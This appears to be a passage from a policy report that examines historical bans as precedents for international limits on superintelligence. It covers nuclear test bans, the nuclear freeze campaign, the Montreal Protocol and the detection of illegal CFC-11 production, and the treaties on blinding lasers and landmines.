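Unlike the Baruch Plan, the campaign against nuclear testing had the support of people who felt personally harmed. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with more than twice the predicted force. Fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Scientists then found that milk and children's teeth contained strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions that collects in bones. Parents could object to this contamination even if they had no opinion on nuclear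 strategy.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated. The moratorium had no treaty or inspectors. The Soviet Union ended it by resuming tests in September 1961, and the next month set off the largest bomb in history.

Tests in the open air were easy to detect, because they scattered debris that aircraft could collect far beyond the testing country's borders. American aircraft had detected the first Soviet test this way. Small underground explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. President John F. Kennedy's negotiators asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. They could not agree, and in August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space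 and under water but allowed them underground. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

The three governments complied, apart from some leaks from underground tests. France and China did not join, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Fallout declined, but the arms race continued, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty removed much of the pressure for a complete ban by removing the harm that people had noticed. An AI law that stopped companies from releasing dangerous models but let them keep developing such models privately could have the same effect.

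A 1974 US-Soviet treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, it was still held up in the Senate during the Reagan administration because of arguments over Soviet cheating. Seismologists estimate an explosion's size from the shaking it causes. The arguments arose partly because the hard rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet test could look larger than it was. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and the treaty took effect two years later. Governments that agreed on a compute threshold would need a similar way to settle disputes about training runs close to the limit.

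### A treaty that works without being in force

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions. It cannot take effect until 44 named states with nuclear technology have all ratified it, and nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Testing nearly stopped anyway. Countries had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the treaty. Since then, India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea has tested six times. In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, counts 188 signatures and finds no state openly violating the ban. He says the monitoring network, which detects explosions and radioactive particles in the air, performs better than the negotiators expected.

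The halt in full nuclear tests is the best nuclear precedent for a ban that countries obey without a binding law. The leading powers gave up fairly little, though, because they already had reliable designs and decades of test data, and could maintain their weapons with computer simulations and experiments too small to start a chain reaction. The halt also kept newcomers from catching up. Experts interviewed in Losey (2025), *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US*, warn that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and improve their knowledge. An AI company that stopped training frontier models would give up much more, because its lead depends on continuing to train them.

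The treaty allows short-notice inspections only once it is in force. This matters for very small explosions. In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting one in June 2020 at its Lop Nur test site. Kimball reports that data from the monitoring network and other seismic stations are inconclusive, and without an inspection nobody can settle the question. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Trump has also accused Russia of testing, and that both countries deny it.

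A state can hide a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock, a technique called decoupling. On 30 September 2026 the US nuclear weapons agency set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the allegations against China. Better detection makes hidden tests riskier, but inspection at Lop Nur would still be more convincing than better seismometers in another country.

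### Threats to test and the end of New START

In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant missile tests. As of October 2026 the United States had not resumed explosive testing. Kimball expects Congress and the public to resist any attempt to do so.

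Limits on the number of weapons have fared worse. New START, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces at 1,550 deployed warheads each, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) says this left the two countries without such a limit for the first time in decades, and mentions a reported informal understanding to avoid drastic steps for six months. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports that Moscow had offered to keep to the limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

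China has little reason to accept. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. When the three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised to talk about nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations. Washington has also been pressing Beijing for visits to each other's nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026).

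The test ban has outlasted the warhead limits even though it never became binding. One reason may be that it has no expiry date, so a government has to do something conspicuous to end it, whereas a treaty with a deadline can lapse because its members are busy or on bad terms.

### The campaign for a nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, wrote a short appeal asking the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She wanted a demand that people without technical knowledge could understand. Both countries already had more than enough weapons to destroy each other, so she argued that both could safely stop there.

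Pacifist groups such as the Quakers' American Friends Service Committee first took up the idea of a freeze, followed by doctors, unions, city councils and Protestant churches. In March 1982 more than 150 town meetings in Vermont voted for a freeze, and that June about a million people demonstrated in New York. The Catholic bishops, who were allies of President Ronald Reagan on abortion, approved a letter in May 1983 that called for agreements to halt new nuclear weapons. This broad coalition had no equivalent of Bannon, and most conservatives opposed a freeze, arguing that it would preserve Soviet advantages and that Moscow would cheat.

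In 1982 the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in nine, losing only in Arizona. About 60 per cent of those who voted on it were in favour. These referendums had no legal force, since a state cannot make foreign policy, but members of Congress could see from them what their own voters thought. The House had rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, but on 4 May 1983 it passed one by 278 to 149, with 60 Republicans in favour.

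The resolution called for Reagan to negotiate a freeze that both sides could verify. It did not stop any weapon, and opponents had added an amendment that would end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. Three weeks later the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile with ten warheads. Some members supported both, which let them satisfy the campaigners while giving up little. The Senate set the freeze aside that October by 58 to 40. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, endorsed the freeze and lost 49 states, though mostly for other reasons. The two superpowers never adopted a freeze.

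Campaigners for a superintelligence ban could repeat this experience. A large majority for a resolution would show that the idea was popular, but a vote on binding limits or data centre funding would better test what Congress was willing to do.

### Did the freeze movement change Reagan's policy?

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them under inspection. The treaty went further than a freeze because it eliminated existing weapons, but it covered only one class of missile.

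In *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), the historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit. His evidence includes interviews with Reagan's officials. Robert McFarlane, one of Reagan's national security advisers, told him that the White House had seen the freeze as a threat to Reagan's re-election and to congressional support for its weapons programme. Wittner also notes that in April 1982, as the campaign was growing, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Members of his administration had talked early in his presidency about surviving one.

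Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, makes a more limited claim in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998): protest sometimes made American governments more willing to negotiate. He argues that pressure from the freeze movement helped bring the Reagan administration to talks on long-range weapons in 1982. This is easier to establish than influence on a treaty five years later, because the decision came soon after the protests and the administration had been in no hurry to begin talks.

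The rival explanation is that Gorbachev's policy was decisive. In November 1981 Reagan had offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Protests in Western Europe had encouraged him to make an offer, but some of his advisers liked this one because they expected Moscow to refuse, and it did. The American position on these missiles changed much less between 1981 and 1987 than the Soviet one. Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans. He accepted inspectors, and in February 1987 he stopped making the deal conditional on limits to Reagan's missile defence programme. The freeze movement had lost most of its momentum by then.

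Many conservatives add that NATO gave Gorbachev a reason to bargain by deploying its missiles in 1983 despite the protests. If the protesters had stopped the deployment, Reagan would have had fewer missiles to trade.

The peace movement may have influenced Gorbachev's decisions, because he listened to parts of it. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces how Western scientists and doctors worked with Soviet colleagues who had access to Gorbachev. In 1986, American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site, which helped show that Moscow would allow verification. But small groups of experts made most of these contacts, and they would have achieved little under a Soviet leader unwilling to listen.

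The freeze movement probably made Reagan start negotiating sooner and speak more carefully about nuclear war. The evidence that it produced the INF Treaty is much weaker, since the same American offer failed under three Soviet leaders and succeeded under a fourth. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

### Nuclear analogies in writing on AI

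Many of the ideas in proposals to control AI come from nuclear history. Hatz sorts the 43 works in her review into four groups: the early years of the technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. These writers borrow different ideas from each period, so an argument against one analogy may not apply to another.

The most popular model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons. Most of the analyses that Hatz reviews also stress the model's limits, because software is harder to track than uranium and the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Some researchers therefore propose tracking AI chips, as governments track nuclear material. The supply chains are similar in that few companies can make advanced chips or enriched uranium. But chips give off no radiation for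 inspectors to detect, and anyone can copy model weights once they leak, which is not true of nuclear material.

Another proposal, from Hendrycks and colleagues, borrows from deterrence. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", states would hold back from seeking dominance through superintelligence because rivals could sabotage their AI projects. Zaidi and Dafoe describe an uncomfortable precedent from 1949, when the military analyst George Eliot wanted the United States to tell Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. Truman's government did not try this, partly because an attack would probably have led to a general war. Threats of sabotage might be less dangerous than threats of nuclear attack, but states would still have to agree on which projects justified them.

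Writers have drawn conflicting lessons from the Baruch Plan. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies the episode to superintelligence, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The test bans support this view. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, the group that drafted Sobel's bill, blames the plan's failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and says that what they give up in arms control is largely symbolic. That is hard to accept for 1946, when the Soviet Union would have had to reveal the location of its atomic sites to the only country that could bomb them.

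Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, draw a more useful lesson by comparing the plan with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The superpowers supported that treaty once each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. On this view, the United States and China are unlikely to agree on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. Zaidi and Dafoe identify a reason this may never happen. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can retaliate against any attack, but nobody knows of a point at which more capable AI stops being useful.

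Hatz also values the analogy because it makes radical proposals easier to discuss. Her selection of sources makes a positive verdict more likely, because she included works that aimed to draw lessons from nuclear history and excluded those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth. She reports the main criticisms, including that there is no shared view of AI's dangers like the one of nuclear dangers after Hiroshima. The Baruch Plan failed despite that shared view and the evidence of two destroyed cities.

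## The phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals

In September 1987, two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says members have now phased out 99.5 per cent of these chemicals. However, factories in China secretly made one of them for about five years before scientists reported the violation. The chemicals were useful and profitable, so it is harder in this case to argue that states gave up only what they did not want.

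### Limits, trade rules and money

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and made the bubbles in insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them up and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, which absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

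The United States and several European countries soon banned CFCs in most aerosol cans, but banning this one use in a few countries held emissions down for only a few years. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), by the treaty's scientific panel, shows the effect on one of the main CFCs. Emissions of CFC-11 fell from about 350,000 tonnes in 1974 to below 300,000 around 1980, but were back at about 350,000 by 1987 because manufacturers of foam and refrigerators were using more.

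The Montreal Protocol limits production and trade instead of emissions, because governments can watch a few chemical plants more easily than millions of refrigerators. Members tightened the phase-out schedule twice in five years.

| Agreement | CFC limits for developed countries | CFC limits for developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at 1986 levels, then cuts of 20% and 50% by the late 1990s | The same cuts, ten years later |
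| London, 1990 | End production by 2000 | End production by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End production by 1996 | End production by 2010 |

The treaty makes such revisions fairly easy. Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. If members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty, and the change binds all members without new ratifications. A compute threshold would need a similar procedure to keep up with better algorithms.

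Members may not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so the market left for those countries shrank as more joined. But trade limits alone did not persuade China and India, which expected to build refrigerators for hundreds of millions of people and saw no reason to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. The Ozone Secretariat's *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lists only "technical assistance" for poorer members. In 1990 members added a fund to cover the extra cost of switching away from CFCs, and both countries then joined. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the treaty. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the fund's next three years, about half of it left over from earlier contributions.

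### Why DuPont changed sides

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and opposed strict regulation for more than a decade. It disputed Molina and Rowland's theory, but promised publicly to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health. It looked for substitutes in the late 1970s and largely gave up around 1980, because the candidates cost several times as much to make and no customer would pay extra while CFCs were legal.

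In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica disappeared each spring. The following year DuPont and the main American industry lobby accepted international limits on CFCs. They had a commercial reason to prefer a treaty. Environmentalists were suing the US government to make it regulate CFCs, and American rules alone would have left European competitors free to keep producing them.

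DuPont still resisted a complete phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had already thinned over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont expected to profit from the change. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it was well placed to sell more expensive replacements once a treaty removed the cheaper product. That explains why the company wanted limits to apply to everyone. It doesn't explain the sudden reversal in March 1988 as well, and the new evidence and the old promise probably mattered more in that decision.

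Most uses of these chemicals had no substitute on sale when governments signed the treaty. The treaty's limits created a market for substitutes, and companies then found them faster than they had predicted. Some companies saved money. The Canadian telephone manufacturer Northern Telecom, for example, changed its production methods so that it no longer needed CFCs to clean circuit boards.

This is encouraging for supporters of a superintelligence ban, because it shows that a government can ban a technology before it is cheap to give up. But refrigerator buyers wanted cold food, and another gas could keep it just as cold. Narrower AI tools might likewise satisfy a hospital or a bank, but they would not satisfy a company that aims to build superintelligence. CFCs were also a small part of DuPont's business, whereas frontier models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

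The American government also had an unusually easy choice. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and prevent harm worth trillions, mostly deaths from skin cancer. By its figures, the United States would have gained even if it had acted alone. Downs and his co-authors would call that a shallow commitment, despite the size of the cuts.

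### Working out that somebody was cheating

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and the ban covered the whole world from 2010. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators still leaked the gas, but less remained to leak each year, so emissions should have kept falling.

Scientists can estimate global emissions of a chemical from changes in its concentration in the air. A molecule of CFC-11 lasts about 55 years on average before sunlight destroys it, so at a concentration of 230 parts per trillion, roughly 4 parts per trillion disappear each year. If the concentration falls by only 1 part per trillion, new emissions must have replaced the other 3. Chipperfield and colleagues calculate that 100,000 tonnes of CFC-11 adds 4.3 parts per trillion to the atmosphere, so 3 parts per trillion is about 70,000 tonnes.

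Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline in the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated emissions at 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, 13,000 tonnes more than the average for the previous decade.

Changes in high-altitude winds can slow the destruction of CFC-11, and the group thought these might account for up to half of the apparent increase. They could not account for all of it, because the gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by 50 per cent, and simulations reproduced a widening only if emissions rose. For the demolition of old buildings to be the cause, the share of CFC-11 escaping from old products each year would have had to double over 15 years. This was unlikely, which left new production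 as the remaining explanation.

Air samples from an observatory in Hawaii gave the first clue to where the CFC-11 was coming from. Autumn samples taken after 2012 that contained more CFC-11 also contained more of other industrial chemicals typical of eastern Asia.

Two stations closer to the source, at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, allowed a better estimate. Both normally record clean background air, but their readings spike when the wind brings pollution from nearby. Researchers fed weather data into computer models to calculate where the air in each spike had been. They started with a rough map of emissions, simulated the readings it would produce at the stations, and adjusted the map until the simulated readings matched the real ones. Because the wind models are the largest source of error, four research groups did the analysis separately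 with four methods.

All four found the increase in eastern China, especially in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues published the result in *Nature* in May 2019. *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the researchers' account in Dialogue Earth, puts the rise at around 7,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2017, which roughly doubled the region's emissions. Old foam could not easily have produced so much. One estimate put all the CFC-11 left in products across China in 2013 at 54,000 tonnes, yet the eastern provinces alone emitted about 56,000 tonnes over the next four years.

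### Inside the foam factories

The atmospheric study could not identify the industry responsible, according to University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, but campaigners already had. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), which investigates environmental crime, published *Blowing It*, with evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces were using CFC-11 to make foam. Producers and traders told EIA investigators posing as buyers that most of the industry used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and made better foam. Sales conversations are weak evidence about a whole industry, but laboratory tests later found CFC-11 in foam samples from some of the companies.

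Thirty years after the treaty, the legal substitutes were good enough for most of the world but still not the cheapest choice for a small foam maker that expected nobody to check. The EIA found that inspectors rarely visited these factories, according to Space Daily's *China to beef up CFC inspections as UN investigates illegal emissions*.

China reacted quickly but at first found little. Officials inspected 1,172 companies, closed two illegal plants in Liaoning and Henan, and seized 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11, according to Cooling Post, a refrigeration news site. The Chinese embassy in London wrote to the *Guardian* about a separate check of 19 foam companies. According to the summary in EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, officials had detected CFC-11 at one company, cleared 12 and were still investigating six. China Daily reports that the authorities seized another 84 tonnes in cases between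 2010 and mid-2018.

These amounts are tiny compared with what the factories seem to have made. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park et al., 2021) estimates unreported production at about 118,000 tonnes (range 74,000 to 165,000). Later modelling of leaks from old products suggests this estimate may be too high. If it is roughly right, Chinese officials seized about a thousandth of the total.

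Enforcement tightened in 2019. A UN Environment Programme (UNEP) document describes training for 370 local officers, including on portable test equipment. Ten legal producers of a related refrigerant set up a hotline and a reward fund for informants. Other treaty members also put pressure on China. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* reports that they included the treaty's fund in their review, which raised the possibility of financial penalties. China had earlier received money from the fund to close its CFC plants.

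By 2019 eastern China's CFC-11 emissions had returned to their pre-2013 level, and global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes in a year. Given the timing, exposure and enforcement probably caused much of the decline. But emissions of CFC-12, which factories often produce along with CFC-11, had already dropped sharply in eastern China after 2016, so some producers may have stopped before anyone accused them.

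### Five years and several blind spots

The increase began in 2013 and became public in May 2018. Part of the delay was unavoidable. Changes in the winds can distort a single year's emissions estimate by nearly as much as the illegal factories raised emissions, so scientists needed several years of data to be confident. The instruments at Gosan also recorded stronger pollution from 2013, but the analysis that traced it came out in 2019.

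The ozone layer could tolerate the delay: Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the extra emissions will postpone its recovery by five to 16 months globally and by up to three years over Antarctica. A secret project to build superintelligence might take less than five years, and its effects might be irreversible.

Some of the extra CFC-11 may have come from unmonitored regions. A station can usually locate only emissions released within about 1,000 kilometres of it, so the stations do not cover South America, most of Africa or large parts of Asia, including much of China. Eastern China accounts for about 60 per cent of the global increase, with an uncertainty range of 20 to 100 per cent.

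### Why CFCs were easier to ban

A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so negotiators could deal with a few firms whose engineers knew what was feasible. Production of advanced AI chips is concentrated too. But the Chinese violation came from small, hidden plants using well-known chemistry, and small, hidden developers could similarly violate an AI ban if training a dangerous model became cheap.

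CFCs also had almost no military value. Armies used ozone-destroying chemicals to clean electronics and put out fires in tanks, but none expected them to decide a war. A government that suspected its rival of making CFCs could wait years for better evidence without risking defeat. This helps explain why members could postpone any penalty until scientists had confirmed the EIA's findings.

The treaty's greatest advantage was that the banned chemicals escape into the air and stay there for decades. Stations in South Korea and Japan could detect a Chinese violation without China's permission, so the treaty did not depend on inspectors entering factories. Training an AI model leaves no such trace. Satellites might detect a large data centre or its heat, but not what its chips were computing.

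### Compliance in 2026

The treaty's largest remaining problem is probably a legal exemption that lets companies make unlimited amounts of ozone-destroying chemicals as feedstocks, meaning ingredients they turn into something else. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and Lickley, 2026) explains that negotiators assumed only 0.5 per cent would leak and that use would decline. Leakage is now typically 3.6 per cent, and use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to the trade site Refindustry. If this continues, ozone outside the polar regions would recover in 2073 instead of 2066. The exemption could therefore do several times as much damage as the illegal Chinese factories. Anyone drafting an exemption for AI research or medical models should expect companies to use it more than they predict today.

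Members have had more success with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators. HFCs do not harm ozone, but they warm the climate, so in 2016 governments extended the treaty to reduce them. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) says that almost all members have met their first targets and that world production and consumption peaked in 2023. However, measurements still show more of one compound, HFC-23, in the air than countries' reports can explain.

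The ozone layer is recovering. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. But *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports the WMO's warning that scientists are losing the ability to track the recovery.

At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, members discussed new monitoring stations for the regions that lack them, but could not agree on arrangements for host countries. They also put off a decision on measures against illegal trade until next year. If somebody opened a large CFC plant in South America now, scientists would probably see the effect in the global average after a few years, but they might not be able to identify the country.

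## Landmines, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

The ozone treaty eventually included every country that mattered, but campaigners for other bans have often had to proceed without the great powers. In October 1995 governments met in Vienna to revise the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement on weapons that are excessively cruel or hard to aim at soldiers alone. They banned lasers designed to blind people, and America, Russia and China consented, but they could not agree on landmines. Two years later campaigners and middle-sized states wrote a landmine treaty without those three powers. Five of its European members have recently left it. Talks on autonomous weapons began under the CCW in 2014 and have not produced a treaty.

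### A narrow ban on blinding lasers

At a Red Cross conference in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland tried to have the use of lasers against people declared illegal. Other governments objected, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, a history by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). American military lawyers thought these lasers were already lawful. The reasoning in a US memorandum reproduced by the ICRC was that armies may use weapons designed to kill or disable soldiers, so disabling them doesn't make a weapon illegal. Supporters of a ban answered that many wounds heal, but a retina burned by a laser can't be repaired.

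In January 1995 the American delegate, Michael Matheson, said a ban would hinder legitimate uses of lasers more than it would help anyone. Human Rights Watch reports that on 1 September Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and backed negotiations. Governments adopted the protocol six weeks later.

The wording helps explain the change. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids the use or transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. A laser built to destroy a tank's sights remains legal, even if it blinds the gunner looking through them. Lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, which modern armies depend on, also remain legal. The protocol does not ban making or keeping blinding lasers. The Pentagon gave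 up little beyond a few programmes, including a rifle-mounted laser that it cancelled that October, and it gained some protection for its own pilots and gunners.

*New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996) describes the ban on blinding lasers as the first time in more than a century that states had banned a specific weapon before armies deployed it widely. The word "widely" matters because a Chinese state company was already advertising a portable laser that could blind people at two or three kilometres.

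More than 100 states have joined the protocol, including China, Russia and, since 2009, the United States. No army is known to have used lasers to blind enemy soldiers on a large scale. But the protocol has no inspectors, and armies have adopted dazzlers, lasers meant to blind people only temporarily. Lasrick's *How Governments Are Getting Around the UN's Ban On Blinding Laser Weapons* quotes a warning that a beam bright enough to dazzle at 300 metres can damage eyes permanently at 50. If the beam widens in proportion to distance, it is 36 times as intense at 50 metres as at 300. A soldier who fires a legal dazzler too close can therefore cause the injury the protocol was meant to prevent.

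The ban on blinding lasers has probably helped by stopping the American programmes and making the weapons disreputable to sell. It is less clear how many armies would otherwise have bought them, since a soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot that person instead. Supporters of a superintelligence ban can cite the protocol as proof that governments sometimes act before a technology spreads. But governments did so here by restricting almost nothing their armed forces wanted, whereas the Sanders and Casar bill would also stop much of what AI companies already sell.

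### How campaigners went around the great powers

According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, the Vienna conference finished its work on lasers but not on landmines. In May 1996 the convention's members agreed to restrict antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or touches a wire, but armies could still use them.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, founded by six charities in 1992, wanted a total ban. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them to return to Ottawa in 14 months to sign one. Norway, Austria, South Africa and others worked with the campaign on the treaty text. The campaigners could show the public thousands of people who had lost legs, many of them farmers and children injured long after a war had ended.

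Governments negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds majority to settle disputes, so no single country could block it. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay and permission to keep mines that protect anti-tank mines. The other governments refused, and the United States did not join the 122 states that signed in December.

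The treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, and requires members to destroy their stocks within four years. Members report on their own progress, and the treaty has no permanent inspectorate like the one for chemical weapons. Britain, France and Italy gave up mines they had made or exported, but these weapons were probably not decisive. A Red Cross study of 26 conflicts, published in 1996 and endorsed by dozens of military commanders, found that antipersonnel mines had rarely affected the outcome of a war.

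### Stockpiles, trade and casualties

Treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. More than 50 countries once made mines, and about a dozen still do or might. Open trade in mines between governments almost stopped in the 1990s. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's research project, recorded about 25 casualties a day in 1999 and nine a day in 2013. By 2024 casualties had risen to about 17 a day, or 6,279 in the year, with heavy losses in Myanmar and Syria.

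The treaty explains only part of the earlier fall. Wars had ended in Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique, and charities were clearing old minefields. The figures also include casualties from unexploded shells and from improvised mines, which rebels make themselves. But a mine that a government destroyed in 2000 cannot injure anyone now, and casualty counts don't include the deaths and injuries this has prevented.

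Some countries outside the treaty also changed their behaviour. The United States has barely used antipersonnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991, and China says it has cut its stockpile from an estimated 110 million to under five million. In *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower argues that the treaty changed what even non-members considered acceptable. But Congress stopped American exports in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the campaign against mines may have influenced American policy more than the treaty did. China's cut may also partly reflect the deterioration of old mines and the 1996 rules it accepted, which outlaw mines that metal detectors cannot find.

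Restraint by non-members has also been fragile. President Trump loosened the American limits on mines in 2020, and President Biden restored most of them in 2022. In November 2024, Biden agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which had promised as a treaty member never to acquire any. The stigma against mines has not stopped Russia from laying them across large parts of Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in 2022.

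### Five withdrawals and a disputed suspension

No state had left the treaty before 2025. That March the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal, and Finland, which like the other four borders Russia, followed in April.

| Country | Parliament's main vote | Notice to the UN | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 16 April 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
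| Lithuania | 8 May 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 4 June 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 19 June 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 25 June 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The withdrawals were legal because Article 20 lets a member leave six months after giving notice and explaining its reasons. The five governments said that the threat from Russia had grown and that their armies should have every weapon available to Russia, which had never joined the treaty. Mines slow attackers and need few soldiers, which appeals to Finland because its border with Russia is about 1,340 kilometres long. Finland had joined only in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines, so it has to pay for a new stockpile.

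The Red Cross and the campaign objected that the treaty exists for such times, because a promise not to use a weapon means little if it applies only in peace. They also pointed out that the five countries would be laying the mines in their own soil and would mostly injure their own people. Anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, can stop tanks. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty, so a border with Russia did not make leaving inevitable, though Norway's is much shorter and easier to defend.

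Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because if a member is at war when the six months run out, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree to leave in June 2025, but the government then told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty has no clause on suspension. General treaty law allows it in some cases, including when circumstances have changed fundamentally, as they do in a full-scale invasion. Several members formally objected. They argued that the treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances" and that a right to suspend it in wartime would make the wartime limit on withdrawal pointless. The objectors seem to have the better legal argument, but they have no practical way to make Ukraine comply, and few governments would want to punish a country under attack.

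Lithuania had already left the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, on 6 March 2025.

The landmine treaty has survived the withdrawals and still has about 160 member states, but the withdrawals show that a ban is likely to lose first the members that must sacrifice the most to keep it. Portugal gave up almost nothing by joining, while Finland kept the ban for thirteen years and left when the sacrifice began to look large. A superintelligence treaty with the same exit clause would have a worse problem, because a government could give notice, prepare its chips and legally start a forbidden training run six months later.

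### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

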